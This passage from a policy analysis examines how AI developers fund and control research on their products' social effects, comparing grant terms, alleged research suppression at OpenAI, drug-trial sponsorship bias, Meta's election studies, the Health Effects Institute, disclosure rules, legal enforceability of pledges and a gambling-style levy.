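The teenage grants have a different weakness, because OpenAI strongly encourages grantees to publish but doesn't require them to. Nothing in the call lets OpenAI block publication, but grantees may have to sign an agreement whose terms the call doesn't describe. A psychologist who found serious harm could probably publish it, but if she decided not to, perhaps because she hoped for a second grant, the public might never learn about it.

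In its agenda, Anthropic asks for public updates at key milestones but doesn't say who can review or delay a paper. Those terms may be in the fund's request for proposals or its grant agreements. Anthropic was more specific about its earlier small awards, asking recipients to present and share their findings within six months of receiving the money.

### Freedom inside the companies

Employees have less protection than grantees, because their employer owns the data and can decide not to publish. The most serious recent complaint is about OpenAI. In December 2025, Wired reported that the company had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's economic downsides, such as job losses, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left.

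One of them was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) relays Wired's account of his farewell message, which described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, the team's head, Ronnie Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, who is known for political damage control. That reporting line puts the researchers under an executive whose job is to protect OpenAI's standing with governments, though it doesn't prove that anybody suppressed a paper.

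OpenAI denied the accusation. A spokesman told Wired that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the team's analysis covers disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied to Cunningham's concerns in an internal message. He wrote that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects but was also expected, as the company putting AI into the world, to "take agency for the outcomes".

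Kwon is right that a company that finds its product is hurting people should fix the product as well as write a paper. But his argument could also justify holding back any finding until the company has a solution, and for some job losses it may never have one. The accusation rests largely on anonymous sources, and neither eWeek nor Gizmodo identifies a study that OpenAI blocked.

Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024, had complained before Cunningham did. He wrote that so many people reviewed the company's output from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. Fortune (2024) noted that he wasn't the first person there to have trouble over research they wanted to publish. Heavy review can slow down favourable papers too, so Brundage's complaint is weaker evidence of bias than Cunningham's.

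The dispute has not been publicly resolved. The Exchange, which OpenAI launched six months after Wired's report, gives outside economists some freedom but doesn't change the situation of OpenAI's employees.

Developers sometimes publish findings that make them look bad. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released the results of a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 participants, in which the people who used ChatGPT most each day reported more loneliness. Anthropic reported a steep fall in the junior share of its technical hires in a study of its own workforce.

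However, publishing findings about jobs may not show that a developer is candid. A study that shows AI replacing junior engineers may alarm politicians, but it is also evidence to customers that the product works. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to get regulation that suits it after the company warned about white-collar jobs. The loneliness result is a better example of candour, because evidence that a chatbot makes its users lonelier has no such commercial benefit.

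Outsiders cannot count the papers a company chose not to publish, and some unwelcome studies never begin. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe documents that four Meta employees gave to the US Congress. The employees alleged that the company's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect data on children using its virtual reality headsets, and that Meta had deleted evidence of harm. Meta responded that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy.

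### What sponsorship does to results

Medicine has the best evidence on whether funding matters, because researchers have compared thousands of trials with and without industry sponsors. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of drug and medical device research, combined 75 papers of these comparisons, which covered more than 8,000 trials according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

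The review reports risk ratios. A risk ratio of 1.27 means that an outcome was 27% more common among industry-sponsored studies than among the others.

| Outcome | Papers compared | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results show that the product works | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
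| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| Study blinded people adequately | 13 | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |

If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also more likely to reach conclusions that their results didn't support. The estimate for harms is too uncertain to be useful, ranging from about a third fewer favourable results from sponsored studies to almost three times as many.

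Sponsored studies were no worse on most standard measures of quality, and they were better at blinding (keeping people unaware of who received which treatment). Cochrane's reviewers concluded that the usual checks for bias can't explain the difference. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several other ways the reviewers said sponsors can influence a study, including how they frame the question and present the conclusions. A referee who checks only the methods of an AI company's study could therefore miss the most important choices.

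The comparison can't prove that sponsorship caused the whole difference. Nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random, and a drug company might pay for a large trial only after smaller ones had gone well. Its trials would then succeed more often even if everyone was honest. Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called the evidence "definitive", but the review rated its quality as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Nineteen papers also looked at whether sponsored studies report larger benefits, but their data were too different to combine.

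Newer evidence is consistent with this. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 influential trials that all had some industry funding. Of those funded only by industry, 92% favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those that also had other funding. Shared funding might have made the researchers more independent, or public funders might have chosen harder questions.

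Neither 1.27 nor 92% applies directly to AI research. A drug trial usually has one main outcome that the researchers chose in advance, while a study of chatbots and teenagers could measure sleep, mood, friendships or grades over a month or several years. That gives an AI developer more room than a drug company to choose a flattering measure. But an economist with a university salary may depend less on a developer than a contract laboratory does on a drug maker.

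### Meta's 2020 election studies

The closest precedent for the Exchange is a set of studies on how Facebook and Instagram affect political attitudes, which Meta, then called Facebook, ran with outside academics during the 2020 US election. The terms in Facebook (2020) were unusually protective. Two professors, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, led the outside team and chose its 15 other members. Meta paid for the research but not for the outsiders' time. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance so that nobody could quietly drop an awkward result, and Meta gave up any right to veto a paper.

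Meta expected between 200,000 and 400,000 adults to take part. Some stopped using Facebook or Instagram for a while, and others saw posts in chronological order instead of the order set by the company's algorithm. The first four papers came out in July 2023, two years later than Meta had hoped. Just Security summarised three of the four as finding that subtle changes to Facebook's algorithms and features did not significantly reduce political polarisation.

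Meta also invited Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to observe. He spent more than 500 hours watching meetings and interviewed 41 people. In "Independence by Permission", a commentary in Science, he judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but said the project was not a model for future collaborations. Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, asked him to explain the apparent contradiction.

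Wagner said the outsiders controlled the study design and the interpretation, but Meta decided what was possible. Only Meta employees could handle the raw data, though the outsiders could check the code. Meta rejected proposals to invent new features and test whether they reduced polarisation. It also refused one team's request for data on who followed whom on the platform. After Science had accepted that team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data after all. Wagner couldn't tell whether the earlier refusal was concealment or a misunderstanding.

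Columbia Journalism Review reported a more favourable account from Wagner and several of the researchers, who said Meta provided virtually all the data they requested and didn't try to influence the research. Both accounts could be true, because outsiders can't request data they don't know exists, and former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question honestly but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

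The order of the papers also mattered. Meta's researchers expected the experiments to show small effects and recommended finishing them first. Experiments are also quicker to analyse, which is a good scientific reason to begin with them. Either way, the first headlines suited Meta. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, said the papers added to evidence that its platforms alone have little effect on polarisation. The journal Science objected to his interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal.

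Bak-Coleman and colleagues also object that researchers used different significance thresholds in different studies. The study of people who left the platform found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump, with a p-value of 0.015. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large by chance if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The study tested many outcomes, so the researchers corrected for this, which is good practice. The correction raised the p-value to 0.076, and they reported no significant effect. Meta's own researchers, however, had used a looser threshold of 0.10 when they reported benefits to wellbeing in another study.

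OpenAI's call for the Exchange has fewer safeguards than Meta's project did:

| Term | Meta's election studies | OpenAI's Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for outside researchers | None | A grant, plus monthly pay for an assistant |
| Access to data | Meta's staff held the raw data | Researchers analyse approved data themselves |
| When the company learns the results | Executives outside the team learned them a few weeks before publication | OpenAI's economists receive interim findings |
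| Company review | Meta could remove confidential or personal information but not reject a paper | Covers accuracy, privacy, law and context, with no stated limit |
| Independent observer | Michael Wagner | None mentioned |

The Exchange does better on data access, and paying researchers has advantages that Meta ignored when it ruled out payment. Wagner pointed out that academics in many countries couldn't afford to work for years without pay. But OpenAI could easily copy Meta's ban on vetoing publication.

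### The case for taking the money

Wagner acknowledged that the outside academics couldn't have written these papers without Meta. They had no other way to change what thousands of people saw on Facebook and then survey them repeatedly. Researchers studying AI depend on developers in the same way. If the psychologist wants to know whether a nightly reminder to stop chatting improves sleep, only the developer can give the reminder to a random half of its teenage users.

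Research money from outside the industry is also scarce. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, among the sternest critics of industry funding, observe that technology companies' research budgets are far larger than those of even the best-funded academic laboratories. If outside researchers refused every company offer on principle, the companies' employees would still do the research, with more restrictions on what they could publish and no outsiders to object.

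Company researchers also know things that outsiders take years to learn. Wagner saw Meta's staff readily suggest better methods, and the outside researchers learned how the company stores its data and what it takes to make it usable. An economist working alone might spend months studying a pattern that came from a change in how the developer counted its users.

A company that supports research out of goodwill can stop doing so. Tech Policy Press complained that Meta had no comparable partnership for the 2024 election. A company-funded study can be well worth doing and still be a poor foundation for a field, because the company decides whether there will be another.

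### The Health Effects Institute

A 1977 US law required vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions. Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, recalls that relations between the industry and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were so poor that each side produced "dueling, defensive science". In 1980 American vehicle makers and the EPA launched the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a nonprofit that let them share the cost of research without either side running it.

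The EPA and industry usually contribute roughly equal amounts to HEI. By 1986, 24 car and engine manufacturers shared the industry's part, according to GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), so no single company could threaten the institute by withdrawing. The head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors must both approve HEI's board members. The board appoints two committees of scientists without consulting the sponsors.

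Suppose HEI wanted to know whether tyre dust damages children's lungs. Sponsors could argue for or against the subject when HEI drew up its five-year plan, but would have no say after that. *HEI's Research and Review Processes* describes the next steps. The Research Committee publishes an open call, a separate panel judges the scientific quality of the applications, and the committee recommends which to fund. The board makes a final check on the selection. HEI then monitors the study through progress reports and site visits.

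The Research Committee's role ends when the scientists submit their final report. A Review Committee, which had no part in choosing or supervising the study, then examines the report and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. This independence matters because people who have backed a project for three years may be reluctant to admit that it failed. HEI publishes the report and commentary together, free of charge, whether the findings are positive or negative.

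The scientists can also publish in journals whenever they like. Their report to HEI must cover every analysis they ran, including those that found nothing. HEI has full access to the underlying data and works to make them available to other researchers. It never takes a position on policy, because its board worries that people would read later results as a defence of that position.

HEI's most famous test was a reanalysis of two studies linking fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. The government had used the studies to set air pollution standards in 1997, and industry groups and lawmakers questioned their reliability. HEI organised an independent reanalysis with access to all the data, which confirmed the original findings in 2000, a less convenient result for companies facing the new standards. More recently, Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* described an HEI-funded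 study which found that national limits on exhaust emissions have probably reduced harm to newborn babies. Vehicle makers helped pay for that study, although the limits cost them money.

HEI has produced nearly 400 studies, reanalyses and reviews. Most of this record comes from HEI's own accounts, and a count of reports doesn't show how many changed a decision. Public funding can also be cut, and a joint institute can lose half its income if either side stops paying. The Trump administration proposed eliminating the EPA's research office, one of HEI's listed sponsors, although the American Thoracic Society reported that Senate appropriators defended the office's work.

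An AI version would also need a rule that developers promise usage data as well as money. Scientists can measure exhaust fumes at a roadside without asking a car maker, but they can't measure what teenagers do with ChatGPT without help from OpenAI or the teenagers. The institute's staff would need a secure place to hold the data. The psychologist could then apply to the institute, analyse the records there and publish without a developer's approval. A second committee would check her work.

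HEI may reach AI before anyone builds such an institute. It expects to study the combined health effects of living near data centres.

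## Where can outsiders check the spending, and when can a company be made to pay?

Outsiders can often read about a grant within days of the award, but evidence of payment may take almost two years to appear, and sometimes it never does. Forcing a developer to pay is harder, because a public announcement usually gives nobody a right to the money.

### Where the spending could appear

| Place | What it can show | When |
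|---|---|---|
| Company posts | Announced sums, and sometimes recipients | Whenever the company chooses |
| Grant lists | Recipients, purposes and sometimes amounts | Usually at the award |
| System cards (reports on new models) | Tests of the model, and sometimes who ran them | At the model's release |
| Annual responsibility reports | Activities and measures the company has picked | Yearly, if the company continues them |
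| Securities filings | Total research spending and other large costs | Quarterly and yearly, for listed companies |
| US nonprofit tax returns | Each sizeable grant to a US organisation | Up to ten and a half months after the year ends |
| Delaware public benefit statement | Goals, and progress towards them | At least every two years, to stockholders |

The first four are voluntary or nearly so, and they mostly describe activities rather than spending. Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments, for example, lists a bug bounty programme and an email address for safety complaints under post-deployment monitoring, but no sums. The psychologist might learn from a system card how often a model flatters lonely users, but she wouldn't normally learn what the developer spends on studying those users.

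Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation to give its stockholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must cover the board's goals for the public benefit, the standards for measuring progress, and the facts about how well the company has done. The company doesn't have to include its spending or show the statement to anyone else, unless its charter or bylaws require it.

Anthropic does more than this minimum by publishing a report every year. Its president, Daniela Amodei, writes in the foreword that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith". Anthropic organizes the report by five goals, such as expanding prosperity and sharing AI's benefits, and ends it with a commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company could easily add a table of grants paid to the appendix.

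Willison points out that public benefit corporations don't have to file the public documents that American nonprofits send to the IRS each year. He found Anthropic's early charters only because a researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, had obtained copies from the state of Delaware and shared them online.

### What the share-offering documents add

A company that lists its shares in the US must publish audited accounts, and investors can sue over false statements in its offering documents. Anthropic (2026) filed its offering document publicly on 26 October. OpenAI had submitted a confidential draft in June without deciding when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Outsiders can't check a confidential draft until the company files a public version, which it must do at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to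 investors.

Listed companies' accounts are reliable but not detailed. American accounting rules require a listed company to disclose its total research and development costs, but not how much it spent on training models and how much on studying their effects. The company could also record an economics team's salaries under another heading, such as administration.

Accounting rules treat a binding promise differently from an intention. A company that unconditionally promises a university $30 million over five years normally records the whole amount as an expense when it makes the promise, while a company that only announces a plan to give the money records nothing yet. Outsiders could use this difference to test a larger pledge, but $30 million is less than 0.2% of Anthropic's operating expenses for one quarter, too little to spot in the total.

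Anthropic's programme of matching employees' donations is large enough for outsiders to see. It cost $2.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 6% of operating expenses, according to 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出 株価が5割上がるごとに最大2％追加* (2026), a Japanese report on the final prospectus. For the Public Benefit Fund, Anthropic disclosed the number of shares contributed and the conditions for adding more, but Canelakes found that it hadn't announced a timetable for giving money away.

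Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that decisions made for the public benefit could reduce its revenue, raise its costs and lower its earnings per share in some periods. The warning makes it harder for a shareholder to complain later about a large research grant, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to making one. A prospectus can also include ideals that have no legal force, as ABC News notes of the motto "Don't Be Evil" in Google's 2004 prospectus.

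Anthropic's first annual report as a listed company is due by the end of March 2027. The company could include a line showing how much cash it paid to outside researchers that year and the year before. The figures would be more trustworthy there than in a blog post because investors can sue if they are materially false.

### The OpenAI Foundation's tax return

The OpenAI Foundation has to disclose more about its grants than either company does. It is a 501(c)(3) charity, and OpenAI's nonprofit has long filed Form 990, the annual return that public charities use. Anyone can ask for a copy. The form lists US organisations that received more than $5,000, with the amount and purpose of each grant.

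The main weakness is delay. A charity whose financial year ends in December has until mid-May to file and can extend that to mid-November. If the Foundation paid the economist's university in January 2026, outsiders might not see the grant until November 2027, 22 months later. A charity may also count a grant as an expense when it promises the money, so a grant listed in the filing may not have been paid.

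The return for 2025 was due by mid-November 2026 even with the longest extension. It should cover the People-First AI Fund's December 2025 awards, so readers can start checking them there. The Foundation has published no payment dates for these awards.

The 5% minimum payout applies to private foundations but not to public charities. Five percent of the Foundation's $130 billion stake in OpenAI would be about $6.5 billion a year, compared with the $1 billion it promised to spend in the year from March 2026. A private foundation and its insiders also generally can't hold more than 20% of a company's voting shares. The Foundation held about 26% of OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring, so as a private foundation it might have had to sell part of its stake.

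One can fairly argue against forcing the Foundation to spend 5% a year immediately, because it would have to find good uses for $6.5 billion a year while selling shares that may be hard to sell. But it could publish its own minimum, perhaps starting at 1% and rising over five years, without a change in tax law.

### Who could demand the money

In 1974 the Supreme Court of Iowa held Northwestern Bell, a telephone company, to its pledge to Charles City College, even though the college had closed. The company had promised the new college $15,000 in a letter, to be paid in three equal yearly payments. The court reasoned that a charitable pledge should bind even if the recipient gave nothing in return.

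Many American courts are stricter than Iowa's and ask whether the recipient gave something in exchange or relied on the promise. Even under Iowa's generous rule, the promise must have a specific recipient. The college had a letter that named it, but an economist who reads that a developer will spend $200 million on research has no better claim to the money than anyone else.

A signed grant can solve that problem, depending on its terms. Suppose the developer in the earlier example had stopped paying the psychologist after the first of her three $150,000 instalments. Her university could sue for the other $300,000, unless the agreement let the developer end the grant whenever it liked. If the agreement required only 30 days' notice, the university could no longer afford to follow the 2,000 families. A better clause would make the developer pay the costs that the university can't recover.

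Delaware lets stockholders of a public benefit corporation sue if its directors fail to balance profit against the public benefit. If the company is unlisted, the plaintiffs must own at least 2% of its shares, which would have cost about $30 billion at Anthropic's listing valuation. Now that Anthropic is listed, they need only $2 million worth of shares, or about 23,000 at the closing price on 23 November. A small pension fund could easily afford that.

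Such a suit would still be difficult to win. Delaware law protects directors who make an informed decision in which they have no personal interest, unless no sensible person would have approved that decision. Anthropic's directors could cancel the research fund, spend the money on technical safety work and reasonably say that this served humanity better. Experts told the Associated Press, in the article ABC News ran, that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures whether it benefits society. Most stockholders would also gain financially, at least in the short run, if the company kept the $200 million.

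**State attorneys general** have more power over the OpenAI Foundation, because they supervise charities. They could act if its directors used charitable assets to enrich themselves or to serve OpenAI's commercial interests. They would have a weaker case if the Foundation moved $250 million from economic research to curing disease, since both are charitable purposes.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California also obtained promises from OpenAI before they allowed its restructuring in October 2025. The Foundation keeps the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, a safety committee under the Foundation has power over model releases, and directors must put the mission ahead of profit on safety and security. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about important governance changes. These terms mainly cover control and safety and set no budget for research on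 jobs or wellbeing, so they give an attorney general little basis for demanding that the Foundation pay by a certain date.

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is further from their reach because its shares belong to a company and don't become charitable assets until the fund gives them to a charity.

Consumer-protection agencies could act if a company deceived its customers. The Federal Trade Commission would generally have to show that the claim was misleading and likely to affect what people bought or did. A parent might choose a chatbot because its developer advertised research on teenagers' safety, but few businesses pick a model because its developer funds studies of unemployment insurance. The agency would also have trouble proving deception if the company meant to pay and later changed its mind.

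Such claims can carry some risk. Marc Kasky, an activist, sued Nike over its public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories, and California's highest court allowed the case to continue in 2002. Nike settled the next year by paying $1.5 million to a labour-monitoring group. California's voters later limited such suits to people who had lost money or property, so an activist in Kasky's position probably couldn't bring one today.

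### The same $100 million in four forms

| Form of the promise | Who owns the money | Who can demand it | How the developer can back out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press announcement | The developer | Usually nobody | By changing its plans |
| Signed grants | The developer, until each payment | Each recipient, for its own share | Only as the contracts allow |
| Money in an independent trust | The trust | The trustees already hold it, and an attorney general can stop misuse | It generally can't |
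| Shares in a wholly owned company | A subsidiary that the developer controls | Usually nobody outside | By changing the subsidiary's purposes, unless its terms prevent that |

Anthropic has used something close to the third form, though not for research. In November 2026 it pledged $50 million to a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation, to support local nonprofits through 2027. The charity that runs such a fund legally owns whatever the donor has paid in, and the donor can only recommend where it goes. Canelakes reports that the first $500,000 went to a food bank and three other local causes. American law doesn't require donor-advised funds to pay out a minimum each year, so money that a company can't take back may still reach researchers slowly or not at all.

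The Public Benefit Fund takes the fourth form. Once its board-approved governance is in place, a group of managers will make decisions about grants instead of Anthropic's directors. According to 日本時事新聞, the first four managers will be Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark and Neil Buddy Shah. The first three are co-founders with senior jobs at Anthropic. Shah chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which works on health care in poorer countries. His experience should help the fund give money away well, but he would be one of four managers.

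Protecting a purpose inside a company that someone else owns has proved difficult before. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's kept an independent board under its owner, Unilever, to protect its social mission. Fortune (2026) reports that Unilever dismissed the brand's chief executive during a political dispute, having "informed" the board, and later spun off its ice cream businesses. The board could object, but Unilever still decided who ran the company and whether to keep it.

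The Long-Term Benefit Trust is only a partial safeguard. Mowshowitz reads the offering document as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an earlier account of its design from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a similar limit, in which a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Anthropic could remove much of the doubt by irrevocably giving a research institute, say, $2 billion of the fund's shares, less than 3% of the total.

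### What AI law requires

None of the three best-known sets of rules for advanced AI requires a developer to spend a minimum amount on societal-impact research. The European Union's rules come closest. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused.

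Under Measure 8.2 of the Code's safety chapter, signatories promise that their management bodies will make sure the people responsible for systemic risks get "appropriate resources". These include staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge, but the measure doesn't specify how much of any of them is appropriate.

In the Code, systemic risk means large-scale harm from the most capable models. Signatories must always consider four such risks: loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for others, and the Code's examples include risks to public mental health and economic security. The psychologist's study could therefore concern a systemic risk if the developer concluded that its chatbot might damage teenagers' mental health on a large scale. But the measure covers resources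 for the developer's own risk managers, who could meet their duties without giving her a grant.

Outsiders also see little of the evidence. Signatories send their risk reports to the EU's AI Office and need to publish summaries only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. Partnership on AI criticises arrangements like this, which give more information to regulators but not to the public.

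California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. They must also report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The law sets no budget or staffing level. Its main provision for outside researchers is a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that depends on funding from the state, not developers.

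SB 53 lets developers make enforceable commitments. A large developer must follow its own published framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a developer wrote into its framework that at least 40 full-time employees would study its models' effects after release, California could penalise it for having 12. The developer could still lower the number, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. No company is likely to make this commitment without some pressure. A $1 million penalty is small for a company with Anthropic's revenue, though the publicity might matter more than the fine.

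After amendments, New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar in substance to the Californian law. It also concentrates on severe harms and sets no minimum for research on jobs, education or wellbeing.

In June 2026, amid growing public discontent with AI, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a broader measure, a US sovereign wealth fund, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). The fund could raise far more than any research programme needs, but researchers would benefit only if Congress reserved some of the money for them.

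### How Britain replaced gambling companies' donations

Britain has tried both voluntary and compulsory funding for research into the harms of gambling. For years, gambling companies had to contribute to research, prevention and treatment as a condition of their licences, but the rules set no minimum. GambleAware, the charity that received most of the money, suggested 0.1% of a company's gross gambling yield (the money customers stake minus what they win back). Some companies gave as little as £1. The largest firms promised in 2019 to raise their contributions to 1% by 2023, so they came to provide most of the funding.

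In April 2025 the government replaced the donations with a compulsory levy:

| Part of the levy | Terms |
|---|---|
| Online betting and casinos | 1.1% of gross gambling yield |
| Betting shops and land-based casinos | 0.5% |
| Lower-risk businesses, such as lotteries | 0.1% or 0.2% |
| Treatment | 50% of the money |
| Prevention | 30% |
| Research | 20%, through UK Research and Innovation |

An online casino with a yield of £500 million now pays £5.5 million a year, of which £1.1 million goes to research. Under the old system, it could have met GambleAware's suggestion with £500,000 for all three purposes, or met its legal duty with £1. UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder, now decides who receives the research money, and the casino has no say.

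The government expected the compulsory levy to raise about £100 million a year, and it raised roughly £120 million in its first year. Voluntary donations had brought in around £50 million a year. The increase is good evidence that compulsion raises more money, though much of the extra probably came from companies that had given little, because the largest firms had promised 1%. GambleAware closed in 2026, and some of the charities it had supported waited anxiously to learn who would fund them next. The research will take longer to judge, because a study that began in 2026 has had little time to follow its participants.

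### Would a levy work for AI?

Anthropic's revenue was running at about $67.8 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. A 1.1% charge on all of it would raise about $750 million a year, and a fifth of that would give researchers $150 million. The real figure would be much lower, because a country could tax only the sales it has authority over. But a charge that paid only for research could be small. At 0.1%, Anthropic would pay $68 million a year, more than the $47 million needed for the hypothetical programme of surveys, job studies and monitoring described earlier.

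Deciding what to base the charge on is harder. Every gambling operator already reports its yield, a standard figure, to its regulator, but AI revenue is often mixed with other revenue. Google uses AI to improve a search engine that earns money from advertising, and Microsoft sells AI inside office software. If the law charged only revenue from AI sold separately, Anthropic would pay on nearly all its revenue and Google on very little. An organisation that gives its models away, such as the Allen Institute for AI, would pay nothing however many people used them. A charge on computing power would avoid some of these problems, but it would also fall on universities and on companies that use AI to look for new drugs.

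Britain can also revoke the licence of a gambling company that doesn't pay. AI developers generally don't need a licence to operate, and many of those selling to British customers are abroad. To make them pay, the government would need another penalty, such as fines or exclusion from public contracts.

Opponents could fairly add that gambling research mostly concerns one kind of harm, while AI also helps people learn, work and treat disease. A levy might look like a fine on a useful product, and developers could pass the cost on to customers. At 0.1%, that would add two cents to a $20 monthly subscription, so objections to the principle of a levy seem a bigger obstacle than the price. A better objection concerns who would choose the studies. A government that wants to lead the world in AI may be no keener than a developer to pay for research that embarrasses the industry, so the funding body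 would need as much protection from ministers as from companies.

A levy also wouldn't give the psychologist any data, so a separate rule would still have to require developers to share usage records. Without that rule, developers might become less helpful, reasoning that they had already paid their share.
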